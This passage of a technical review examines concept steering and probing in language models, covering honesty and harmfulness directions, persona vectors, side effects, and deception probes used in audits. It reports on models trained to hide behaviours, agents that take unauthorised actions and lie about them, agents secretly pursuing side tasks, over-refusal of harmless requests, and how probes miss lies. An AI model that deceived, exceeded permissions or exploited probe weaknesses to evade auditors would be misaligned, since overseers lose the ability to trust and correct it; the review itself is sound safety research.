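Two shorter training runs isolate the effect of the steering phases. The model scored 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them. Most of that gain was in quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. Ordinary further training had already raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208.

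Taking the harmonic mean of two averages can also make steering look better than it is. Suppose one text expresses the concept perfectly but is gibberish, and another is fluent but off topic. Both averages are 1, and so is their harmonic mean, even though neither text is useful. When Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, the mid-trained model scored 0.963.

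An earlier test gave similar results. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and reported a concept score of 0.783, a quality score of 1.371 and a harmonic mean of 0.997. All these scores are for turning concepts up. To turn a concept down, Guide Labs subtracts its vector from the hidden states and also changes the token scores as described earlier. Nguyen describes a more direct method that removes the concept's contribution at the concept layer, and illustrates it with a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit.

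These benchmarks test whether an edit has its intended effect, but they would not reveal leakage. If turning up the "sports" concept also made the model write "he" more often, the judge could still give full marks, because it rates only the target concept and the quality of the text.

### Steering CB-LLM

The adversarial training that made edits to CB-LLM succeed more often may also have affected the quality of its writing. Sun and colleagues measured the perplexity of the generated text, which is lower when another language model assigns higher probabilities to the words in it. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

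On film reviews, perplexity was 116 with adversarial training and 59 without it, so keeping the category out of the unnamed neurons may have made the text less fluent. On the other three datasets, the difference was small (for example, 13.0 versus 12.4 on Yelp reviews). Sun and colleagues consider small differences unimportant because perplexity can reach about 500 when text stops being fluent.

They also built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detect whether a user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is benign or toxic, so no single neuron does both jobs. The chatbot detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the edits 91% of the time. Like Steerling's test, this one measures only whether the model follows an edit, not whether an edit can improve its judgement.

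### Correcting missed medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing concepts can correct mistakes, using 400 short medical cases. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of these contained a hazard. Steerling-8B had to say whether each case needed action. An answer counted as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

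For each case, Basu and colleagues compared hazards the model had detected with hazards it had missed, leaving out the case itself, and picked the 20 known concepts whose readings differed most. They then replaced those 20 readings with fixed values at every token and generated a new answer. On the physician-written cases, the model had originally detected 47 hazards and missed 85.

| Edit | Misses fixed (of 85) | Detections broken (of 47) | Hazards detected afterwards (of 132) |
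|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| 20 hazard concepts set to a high value from detected cases | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| 20 random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

The model detected fewer hazards after every edit in the table. The difference between the effects of editing hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the edits disturbed the model generally rather than correcting a specific cause. They report that, of the five fixed values they tried, 0 worked best for the hazard concepts. This is odd, because setting those concepts to 0 turns off information that should help the model recognise a hazard. It is also not a concept intervention in the usual sense, because nobody had established the concepts' true values.

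Much of the change may be due to chance. Half of all readings in the study were below 0.00001, so setting 20 random concepts to 0 would usually change almost nothing, yet 55 of the 132 answers switched. The original answers were randomly sampled, so the same question could get a different answer each time, and Basu and colleagues mention deterministic generation only for two later experiments on another model. If every new answer had a one-in-three chance of detecting the hazard, a rerun without any edit would fix about 28 misses and break about 31 detections. The random edit fixed 26 and broke 29. Basu and colleagues report no rerun without edits, so the effect of the edits can't be separated from chance.

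Steerling was also poor at the task to begin with. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages, so its answers barely indicated whether a hazard was present. Counting more phrases as flags raised these figures to 43% and 33%. Guide Labs describes the released version as a base model, meaning it was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Guide Labs has since launched a platform, Clarity, with an instruction-tuned version that would make a fairer test.

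The released version may not have had the steering phases either. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, the same total as the mid-trained model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. However, they reported a concept contribution of "over 84%" for it, compared with 87.6% for the mid-trained model. Even if the released version did go through the steering phases, they would have prepared it for vectors added in earlier layers, while Basu and colleagues overwrote readings in the concept layer.

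The values they wrote in may also have been unsuitable. They tried values from 0 to 1, whereas Guide Labs gives 2.0 as an example for amplifying a concept and −1.0 for suppressing it. If the software treats the number as a strength rather than a replacement for the concept's reading, 0 would mean no edit. A value of 1 was well above the highest natural reading in the study, 0.63. The output head had received values of 1 earlier in training, when teacher forcing supplied true labels, but probably never for 20 concepts at every token.

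The choice of concepts is another weakness. Basu and colleagues describe Steerling's known concepts as medical, but Guide Labs derived them from a broad collection of web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. Most of them describe topics, so there may be no concept for "this patient needs help now". Some hazard categories had only a handful of cases, so with 33,732 candidates, some concepts would differ between hits and misses by chance. The selection also ignored the direction of the difference, so the 20 selected concepts could include some with higher readings when the model missed a hazard.

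### The same cases with an ordinary model

Basu and colleagues also tested Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no concept layer. It detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe on its hidden states distinguished hazards from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. They subtract the detection rate from the AUC and conclude that the gap between the model's knowledge and its actions is 53 percentage points.

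This gap is exaggerated because it subtracts a detection rate from an AUC, and an AUC of 0.98 does not mean that the probe detects 98% of hazards. The list of phrases also missed valid answers, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. The more generous list raised Qwen's detection rate to 73%.

The probe's task may have been easier than it looks, because a physician wrote 92% of the hazard cases but only 27% of the harmless ones. A probe that recognised only whether the physician wrote a case would reach an AUC of about 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The actual probe reached an AUC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, which suggests that simple differences in wording were enough for most of its success.

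In another experiment, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the 20 strongest to their average level in detected cases changed none of the model's decisions, and neither did doubling that level or editing random features. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edits.

The autoencoder is a more likely cause. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 token states, all from the same 400 cases. About 1,455 features were active for each token, so it had hardly separated the hidden state into distinct concepts, and changing 20 features may have had little effect. A result of exactly zero for every edit could also mean that the edits weren't applied to the model properly. The result is therefore weak evidence about how steering would work with a better autoencoder.

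The most successful method was an ordinary steering vector, the average hidden state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only 4 of 65 detections. Basu and colleagues did not finish the comparison with a random vector at that strength. At half that strength, the steering vector gained a net 10 detections while a random vector lost a net 6, which suggests a real effect.

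The vector was built from the same hazards it was tested on, so it might do worse on new ones. The reported results also leave out harmless messages, so they don't measure false alarms. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care more often for everyone would fix many misses and lose few correct detections, but it would also cause more false alarms. Qwen could already do the task better than Steerling before steering, so the vector's success does not show that ordinary steering works better than a concept layer.

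### Leakage or a different problem

Leakage would explain the failure on Steerling if the output depended on extra information in the hazard readings and overwriting them destroyed that information. The published figures give little support for this. Readings for the edited concepts averaged 0.053 when the model detected a hazard and 0.051 when it missed one. Averages can hide differences between individual concepts, but these readings don't look like the main source of the model's decision. The information it used may instead have been in other known concepts, the unknown concepts or the residual.

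A swap test could separate leakage from the other explanations. Take two texts with the same true label for a concept, and give each text the other's reading while keeping everything else fixed, including the residual. The label remains correct and the new reading is one that the model produced itself. If the output head uses only what the label says, the swap should make no difference. The measurement is the average rise in loss

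$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(y, f(k^{\text{swap}}_i, k_{-i}, u, \varepsilon)\big) - L\big(y, f(k_i, k_{-i}, u, \varepsilon)\big)\right]$$

where $k_i$ is the text's own reading for concept $i$, $k^{\text{swap}}_i$ is the one from the other text, and $k_{-i}$ holds the remaining known readings. In the earlier example, a weapons question with a "harmful" score of 0.9 and a medical question with a score of 0.7 have the same label. Swapping their scores makes the model help with the weapon and refuse the medical question, which exposes the leak.

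Swapping readings between texts with different labels provides the comparison that identifies the other explanations.

| Cause of a failed edit | Swap between texts with the same label | Swap between texts with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| The reading leaks information that the output uses | Loss rises | Output changes, partly for the wrong reason |
| The edit used unfamiliar values | Little effect | Output changes as the concept's name suggests |
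| The concept is irrelevant to the task | Little effect | Little effect |

Researchers should check separately for weak ability by using questions that the model consistently answers correctly, because a model that is nearly guessing has little accuracy to lose. Comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, instead of generating new text each time, would remove the random variation that makes the Steerling results hard to interpret.

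The swap test also has limits. A higher reading may mean that a concept is more strongly present, so the two texts should match in the concept's degree as well as its yes-or-no label. A swapped reading may also conflict with the unchanged residual, as in the example from Verghese and colleagues, so a rise in loss doesn't by itself show leakage. The test finds only leaked information that affects the output on the chosen task. To find the rest, researchers would have to test directly whether a reading predicts something that its label does not.

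## Editing honesty, deception and harmfulness in ordinary language models

Most language models have no concept layer, so most proposals for editing safety concepts look for the concept in a trained model. Steering along directions found this way can make a model lie less, sometimes by a lot. But steering along a direction named after one trait often changes other traits too, and few experiments on honesty include a random direction for comparison. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the concept or from disturbing the model.

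### What goes into a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by contrasting examples. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), for instance, pairs prompts that tell a model to lie with prompts that tell it to be truthful, and builds a lying direction from the differences between the hidden states. The lying prompts order the model to deceive, so the direction may partly represent following that order.

A simple model shows how such extra content gets in. Suppose each property $k$ of an example adds its own vector $d_k$ to the hidden state, and that a share $p_k^+$ of the positive examples and $p_k^-$ of the negative ones have that property. The difference between the two averages is then

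$$v = \sum_k (p_k^+ - p_k^-)\, d_k$$

Suppose all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones are honest, and 90% of the positive examples admit a mistake, compared with 10% of the negative ones. The "honesty" direction then contains the whole honesty vector plus 0.8 times the vector for admitting mistakes. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove this extra component, because it comes from a real difference between the two sets. It disappears only if admissions are equally common in both.

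Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, derived an honesty direction from 50 training scenarios. In each scenario, the model had made a specific error, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. This keeps the topic the same for both prompts, but every honest reply admits an error, so the direction may encode confessing as well as honesty.

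Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, match the examples more closely. They let the model continue several times from the same point, sort the continuations into wanted and unwanted, and take the difference between the two groups at that point before averaging over many points. The context cancels out because both groups share it, but anything that regularly accompanies an honest answer, such as an apology, would remain.

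With a sparse autoencoder, researchers choose a feature and add its learned direction to the hidden state. This needs no contrasting examples, but researchers still use examples to name the feature, usually the texts that activate it most. They could easily label a feature "deception" if it responds to stories about liars.

This extra content comes from the examples or the label, unlike leakage in a concept bottleneck model. The consequence is similar, because editing the named concept also changes something the name doesn't cover.

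### Honesty directions

Several of these experiments use MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. The model first answers a neutral question, which is used to establish its belief, and then responds under pressure to say something else. The test is whether the second response contradicts the first.

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered seven small and medium-sized models on MASK. They compared adding an honesty direction at one layer with spreading the edit over many layers, with the strongest edits in the middle layers. The table gives honesty scores for three of the models.

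| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Steering at one layer made both Qwen models less honest but more than doubled Mistral's score. Spreading the edit across layers beat both alternatives in six of the seven models. The gains may be slightly too high because Góral and colleagues tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and reported results for the whole benchmark. Their "random" comparison spreads the same honesty direction randomly over the layers, so it tests only the edit's placement, not whether the direction matters.

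Herbster and colleagues got larger effects with Llama 3.3 70B by editing only the tokens that looked dishonest. For each token, they measure how far the hidden state extends along the honesty direction $\hat{v}$, which has length 1. If this reading, $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$, is below a threshold $m$, they raise it to a target $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v} \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

Otherwise, the method leaves the token unchanged. It raised the model's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. A variant that moves each token in proportion to its distance from the threshold reached 75.5%.

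The same direction worked in different settings. In *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors must deceive the other players, steering the impostors raised the other players' share of wins from 49% to 95%. In AuditBench, a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, an investigator using the direction found the behaviour in about 80–90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the original benchmark's honesty-steering tool on the same models.

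General damage to the model could explain some of these results, but probably not all of them. An impostor can lose by confessing or by playing badly, and the win rate doesn't distinguish the two. A model can also avoid contradicting its beliefs on MASK by dodging the question. But damage alone would be unlikely to make a model reveal the specific behaviour it was trained to hide. The AuditBench result is therefore the best evidence here that the edit changed something close to honesty, although a change in "willingness to confess" would explain it equally well.

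The direction is less convincing as a measure of honesty. On Llama, ordinary text from general benchmarks often fell near or below the threshold, so the method treated harmless tokens as dishonest and edited them, which made the model less capable. The direction could separate honest from dishonest replies about failures, but its scores for text unrelated to honesty were unreliable.

These results may also help explain why DeLeeuw and colleagues could not stop the same Llama model from lying by turning its deception features up or down. A contrast direction in that model did affect deception in a comparable game, so the failure is more likely due to the features or their labels than to deception being impossible to steer in general. The comparison is imperfect because DeLeeuw and colleagues measured whether the model lied about its role, while Herbster and colleagues measured who won.

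Herbster and colleagues' main experiments do not include a random direction for comparison. Fayyazi and colleagues included one when they steered AI agents' reports about actions the agents had no permission to take. The honesty direction reduced false reports and the random one did not, but the benefit did not appear in an end-to-end test. They concluded that preventing the unauthorised action prevented the lie more reliably than steering did.

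Comparing the chosen direction with a random one shows whether the choice of direction matters, but not whether its effect is specific to honesty. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) adds a useful second check by asking the steered model questions that honesty shouldn't affect, such as whether it prefers blue or red. If those answers change too, the edit is too broad, and the steering score goes down.

### Persona vectors

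Anthropic's persona vector method automates the search for a direction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and generates the contrasting responses itself. Developers can then subtract the resulting vector as the model answers.

They can also use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and removes it afterwards. If the training data would push a model towards sycophancy, the vector already supplies that trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. The trait should then be weaker once the vector is removed.

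Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested what else this changes. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination (making things up), with and without the hallucination vector. Without the vector, the models hallucinated in nearly every test. The table compares how often the models answered harmful requests without the vector and with it at the highest strength tested.

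| Model | Harmful requests answered, without / with vector | Hallucination score with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% / 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% / 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% / 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusal much more than the trait it was named after, possibly because it contains a general willingness to answer. The model would then no longer have had to learn that willingness when the vector supplied it. Fine-tuning on hallucinations teaches a model to answer when it should decline, and this weakened refusal even before any steering. Llama answered 61% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the hallucination data and only 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. General damage is an unlikely explanation because the text stayed coherent and scores on a broad knowledge test barely moved.

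Other side effects may be unwelcome. The sycophancy vector cut Llama's sycophancy score to 27.9%, while the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Changes this small could be noise, since Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also report no comparison with random vectors, so some of the large effect on refusal might come from adding any strong vector during training and then removing it.

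Traits can overlap so much that their vectors have nearly the same effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits of AI agents, including persistence and caution about risk. All five mainly made the model more autonomous. The persistence vector raised measured autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but measured persistence by only 0.52. Each vector affected at least one other trait as much as, or more than, its own.

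In other cases, overlap between vectors causes only small side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

### How common side effects are

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another language model score the text from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, 33–50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, and the median size of these effects was 0.20–0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. The comparison is a little uneven because the median leaves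 out side effects too small to detect, but the gap is large enough to show that most of these effects don't come from disturbing the model in general.

About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. So an edit meant to make a model more forthcoming may work partly by making it explain more. Some safety concepts had few side effects. In the smallest model, steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9 other behaviours, while steering initiative affected 36.

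Side effects are often asymmetric. In the same model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two directions is the same whichever one comes first, so it can't predict both results. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and steering along a direction that overlapped little with the refusal direction could still change refusal. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how an edit changes as it passes through later layers. Without steering the model, they got the sign right for 68–78% of the effects they predicted to be largest, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

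The effects can also vary between models. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to reduce hallucination and then asked them whether they agreed with political statements. The largest shifts were 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. The word "hallucination" gives a developer no reason to expect either shift, and testing a direction on one model is a poor guide to its side effects on another.

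### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that harmfulness and refusal are two concepts, although safety researchers have often treated the direction that makes a model refuse as its representation of harmfulness. They found that hidden states at the last token of the user's message grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Chat models add a few formatting tokens after the message, and at the last of these, hidden states grouped by whether the model would refuse.

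The useful cases are those where harmfulness and refusal don't coincide. For example, a model may refuse a harmless question about how to "kill the lights" in a room because of its wording. The model's internal representations of such requests resembled those of other harmless requests at the end of the user's message, but resembled those of refused harmful requests at the end of the formatting that follows it. This makes it less likely that the harmfulness direction just detects alarming words.

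Zhao and colleagues then steered three models with each direction. Both directions could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. The two edits would seem to do the same thing to someone who looked only at refusals.

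To separate harmfulness from refusal, the team added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering that increases the model's estimate of harm should produce "Certainly", while steering that only makes refusal more likely should produce "No". For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left them at "No". Steering harmful requests away from harmfulness changed the answers to "No", as expected if the direction represents a judgement about the request.

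This is a better test than most because the two explanations predict opposite answers. It is also stronger evidence than the low similarity between the directions (about 0.1 in Llama 2), because similarity poorly predicts the effects of steering. The main experiments don't include a random direction. Adding one might make answers less consistent, but it would be unlikely to push answers to harmless requests towards "Certainly" and, when reversed, answers to harmful ones towards "No".

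The harmfulness direction may still encode more than harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that it varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. An average harmfulness direction therefore depends on which kinds of harm the examples cover, much as the "harmful" score in the earlier example mixed weapons with medicine. A developer who strengthens refusal to make a model more careful may make it refuse more often without changing what it represents as harmful.

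### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to editing a concept is to ask the model to behave differently. Herbster and colleagues report that simple prompts worked better than steering on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They attribute much of the gap to poor training examples and badly chosen layers. Their own honesty edits brought Llama nearly to the level it reached with an honest system prompt, but this doesn't show that steering beats a good prompt. Guide Labs likewise found steering and prompting about equal on Steerling-8B. Steering has a clearer advantage when a prompt is not enough, for instance when someone else controls the system prompt or when fine-tuning has taught the model to hide something.

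Prompts have side effects as well. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) measured them by trying to make Gemma 2 9B more risk-averse. They used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features and assigned 7,278 of them to 46 economic topics. The model had to choose between a stock market fund and US Treasuries. The team either told it in the prompt to be a certain percentage more risk-averse, or kept the prompt the same and increased a single feature.

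Adjusting the feature moved the model towards Treasuries smoothly, while the prompt moved it in jumps. The prompt raised "risk aversion" the most, but it also changed other topics by up to about half as much. Chen and colleagues call this concept leakage, but they use the term differently, to mean that an instruction about one concept activates others.

Some of these changes might be part of the reasoning rather than contamination. "Beta", a measure of how much an investment moves with the market, was among the topics that rose, and a cautious investor has good reason to think about it. So the team used a second test in which risk shouldn't matter, asking the model to choose between projects worth $12 million and $7 million with the same risk. When prompted to be increasingly risk-averse, the model eventually chose the $7 million project. Increasing the feature never changed its answer. On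 a factual question about bond prices and interest rates, the model also still answered correctly when the feature was increased, while prompting could make it answer incorrectly.

This supports the view that the feature made a cleaner edit, but not that it isolates risk aversion. Its public label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts", is much broader. A generally cautious model would also prefer Treasuries and would have no reason to prefer either of two equally risky projects. The published leakage figures cover only the prompts. Adding a feature's direction mostly changes that feature at the point of the edit, so any leakage would be easier to find in later layers. The test is also small, with two questions that have obvious answers, and the main comparison doesn't include a random feature.

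### Strength and method

How strongly to steer is a separate problem from finding a good direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed it for a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of words. As the strength $\alpha$ increases, the probability of the target concept rises in an S-shaped curve. The loss on general text rises too, and for small $\alpha$ the increase is about

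$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs. $M$ measures how much more likely each word is in the positive examples than in the negative ones. The variance is taken over the unsteered model's next-word predictions.

The formula has no linear term in $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so a small step in any direction raises the loss only slightly. Halving the strength cuts this increase to a quarter. Even a pure concept direction would raise the loss, so a small drop in general quality is not evidence of leakage.

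Tests on eleven real models showed the predicted rise in loss and mostly S-shaped curves for concepts including lying, evil and sycophancy. At a very high steering strength, the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. The likeliest next words for "lying" then included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". These words might appear in a text about lies, but producing them is not the same as lying. A judge that only checks whether a concept is present could mistake them for lying.

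In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), judges' scores for traits peaked at a moderate steering strength, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased. Misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded earlier than writing styles. This fits the theory if broken text eventually stops expressing anything a judge can recognise. Testing a direction at only one strength can therefore make it look useless when a weaker edit would have worked.

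The way researchers extract the direction can matter even more. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B and compared hidden states taken from four formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. For fears, one token gave a success rate of about 75%, and each of the other three gave about 10%. That same token worked worst for moods.

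Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose the token separately at each layer, using the one that attended most to the words describing the concept. This raised the overall success rate to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the fixed token used in earlier work. Better training labels and a better choice of layers brought it to about 95%. The concepts were fears, places, personas, experts and moods, so the figures may not apply to deception. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a related case in which the standard method could not extract a persona vector from a model, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked.

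A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable direction for a concept. But if researchers try many methods until one works, the direction they find may produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. They need to test it on new kinds of cases, as Herbster and colleagues did when they took a direction from confessions about work and used it in a game.

### When an impure edit is good enough

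People who use steering can reply that none of this has to matter, because an edit can be useful even if its direction mixes honesty with confession or a longer style of writing. For example, the hallucination vector made the models of Tang and colleagues safer mainly by affecting something other than hallucination. This argument is close to Espinosa Zarlenga's case for benign leakage.

The reply is right when developers can check the result directly and have measured the side effects that matter for their use. For example, Chen and colleagues found that their model's judgements of company news were too optimistic, so they turned down a feature for positive sentiment and used the model's new judgements to trade shares in a historical simulation. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 4.24 to 4.51. For that purpose, it makes little difference whether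 the feature represents optimism, politeness or both.

It can also hold for honesty when someone can check the answer. An investigator who steers a suspect model into describing a hidden behaviour can test whether the model really behaves that way, so an impure direction at most wastes some time on false leads. The AuditBench discovery rate doesn't show how many false leads to expect, since a direction built from confessions might also make a model describe hidden behaviours it doesn't have.

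The reply is much weaker when developers rely on an edit in situations they can't check. On MASK, researchers know what the model believes, but a company whose model handles millions of conversations usually does not, so it has to assume that a direction that reduced lies in the tests will reduce other lies too. If the direction mostly encodes admitting mistakes, the edit may work when a model has missed a bug and fail when the model exaggerates a success or conceals a plan. Whether the edit generalises then depends on what the direction contains, so developers still need to find that out.

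## Using named concepts to audit a model

An auditor reads a model's internal state because its answers alone may not reveal whether it is lying. But if a model answers no when asked whether it has a hidden goal, and its "deception" reading stays low, it still may not be telling the truth.

If the concept is impure, that conclusion can fail in two ways. The reading may respond to something that often accompanies deception, such as an instruction to lie, and stay low when the model lies without being told to. Or the model may represent this kind of deception outside the named concept, either in another named concept or in an unnamed part of its state. In Steerling-8B, it could be among the roughly 100,000 concepts the model learned without labels. Guide Labs finds these less coherent than the known concepts, with typical scores of 0.20–0.30 against 0.35–0.45, so an auditor would have more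 trouble recognising deception there.

### What a low reading is worth

The value of a low reading depends on two rates. The detection rate $s$ is the share of lies that get a high reading, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of honest answers that do. If a share $p$ of all answers are lies, the chance that an answer with a low reading is a lie is

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

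*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that deceive under pressure, gives an idea of realistic detection rates. Its probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979 out of a possible 1. The probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to give them on 1%. The AUC is higher because it covers every threshold, including many that would flag too many honest answers to be usable.

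Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and the probe works at 56.8% detection and 2% false alarms.

| | High reading | Low reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Only 22% of the answers with a high reading are lies. Among those with a low reading, 0.44% are lies, compared with 1% of all answers. At the stricter threshold, 0.82% of the answers with a low reading are lies, so a low reading is almost no evidence that an answer is honest.

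An auditor may instead want to know whether one particular model is deceptive. If the auditor initially puts the probability at 20%, a single low reading at the first threshold reduces it to 10%. Five low readings would reduce it to 0.4% if the probe's misses were independent. But if the "deception" concept doesn't cover the way this model lies, the probe will miss all five lies for the same reason, and the probability should stay at about 10%.

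The calculation slightly overstates the probe's performance. *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn but detections per run, and an honest run of 20 turns would set off at least one false alarm a third of the time if the alarms were independent. The probe also read the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed text written by Gemini, so it could detect signs of deception in the text but not in Gemini's own hidden states.

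### Readings that follow something else

Researchers often train deception probes on a model that they have told either to be honest or to lie, so a probe, like the lying direction from *Can LLMs Lie?*, may pick up the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how good such a probe would look. If both instructions are equally common, it agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

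$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

where $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. For a model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, an instruction detector would seem to be a lie detector with 92.5% accuracy.

The same paper then inserted responses that made no claim, so none could be a lie. The probes still distinguished the two instructions. On the model's own responses in a game, the probes did not rank actual lies consistently.

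*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests for a different confusion, between what is true and what the user expects to hear. It pairs true and false statements with a request to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the false statements are the ones that do what the user asked. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but they did poorly on these reversed cases and on sycophantic lies, which an auditor would particularly want to catch. The probes' success on all five kinds had not shown that they measured honesty, because in each kind the true statements were also what the user expected to hear.

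One remedy is to test on lies that nobody requested. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on instructed deception and tested them on scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceives unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on the other. It also found that success at detecting deception does not always match success at controlling it, as Galeone and colleagues had found with invented names.

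### New kinds of lying

Lies can have little in common with each other. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one test set in which a model tries to pass as human, and another in which it gives a wrong answer about biosecurity because the user seems to be making a weapon. A probe trained on some kinds of lie may therefore miss others.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of 16 kinds of deception. On artificial test data, the matching probe beat a general one for 12 of the 16 kinds, and the probe for evasion reached an AUC of 0.999. But only 8 of the probes ranked among the best three at detecting their own kind, compared with 3 expected by chance. For each of the other 8 kinds, at least three probes named after something else did better than the matching one, so the names are a poor guide to what these probes detect.

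Testing probes to find the best one works only where the probes already work well. For instructed deception, the probe that did best on one half of the data always did best on the other. For models that double down on a falsehood, the rankings of the 16 probes on the two halves correlated at only 0.20. Choosing a probe would be even harder for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect.

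Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) took the opposite approach and trained general probes on far more varied data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false. To score an answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and take the difference between the probe's readings for the two possible replies. This cancels out anything in the context that raises both readings equally.

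These probes detected AI agents secretly working on a second task with an AUC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena benchmark, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. A probe that detected only the instruction to pursue the hidden task would have raised false alarms, because the comparison steps included earlier ones from the same runs, when an agent had the instruction but had not yet acted on it.

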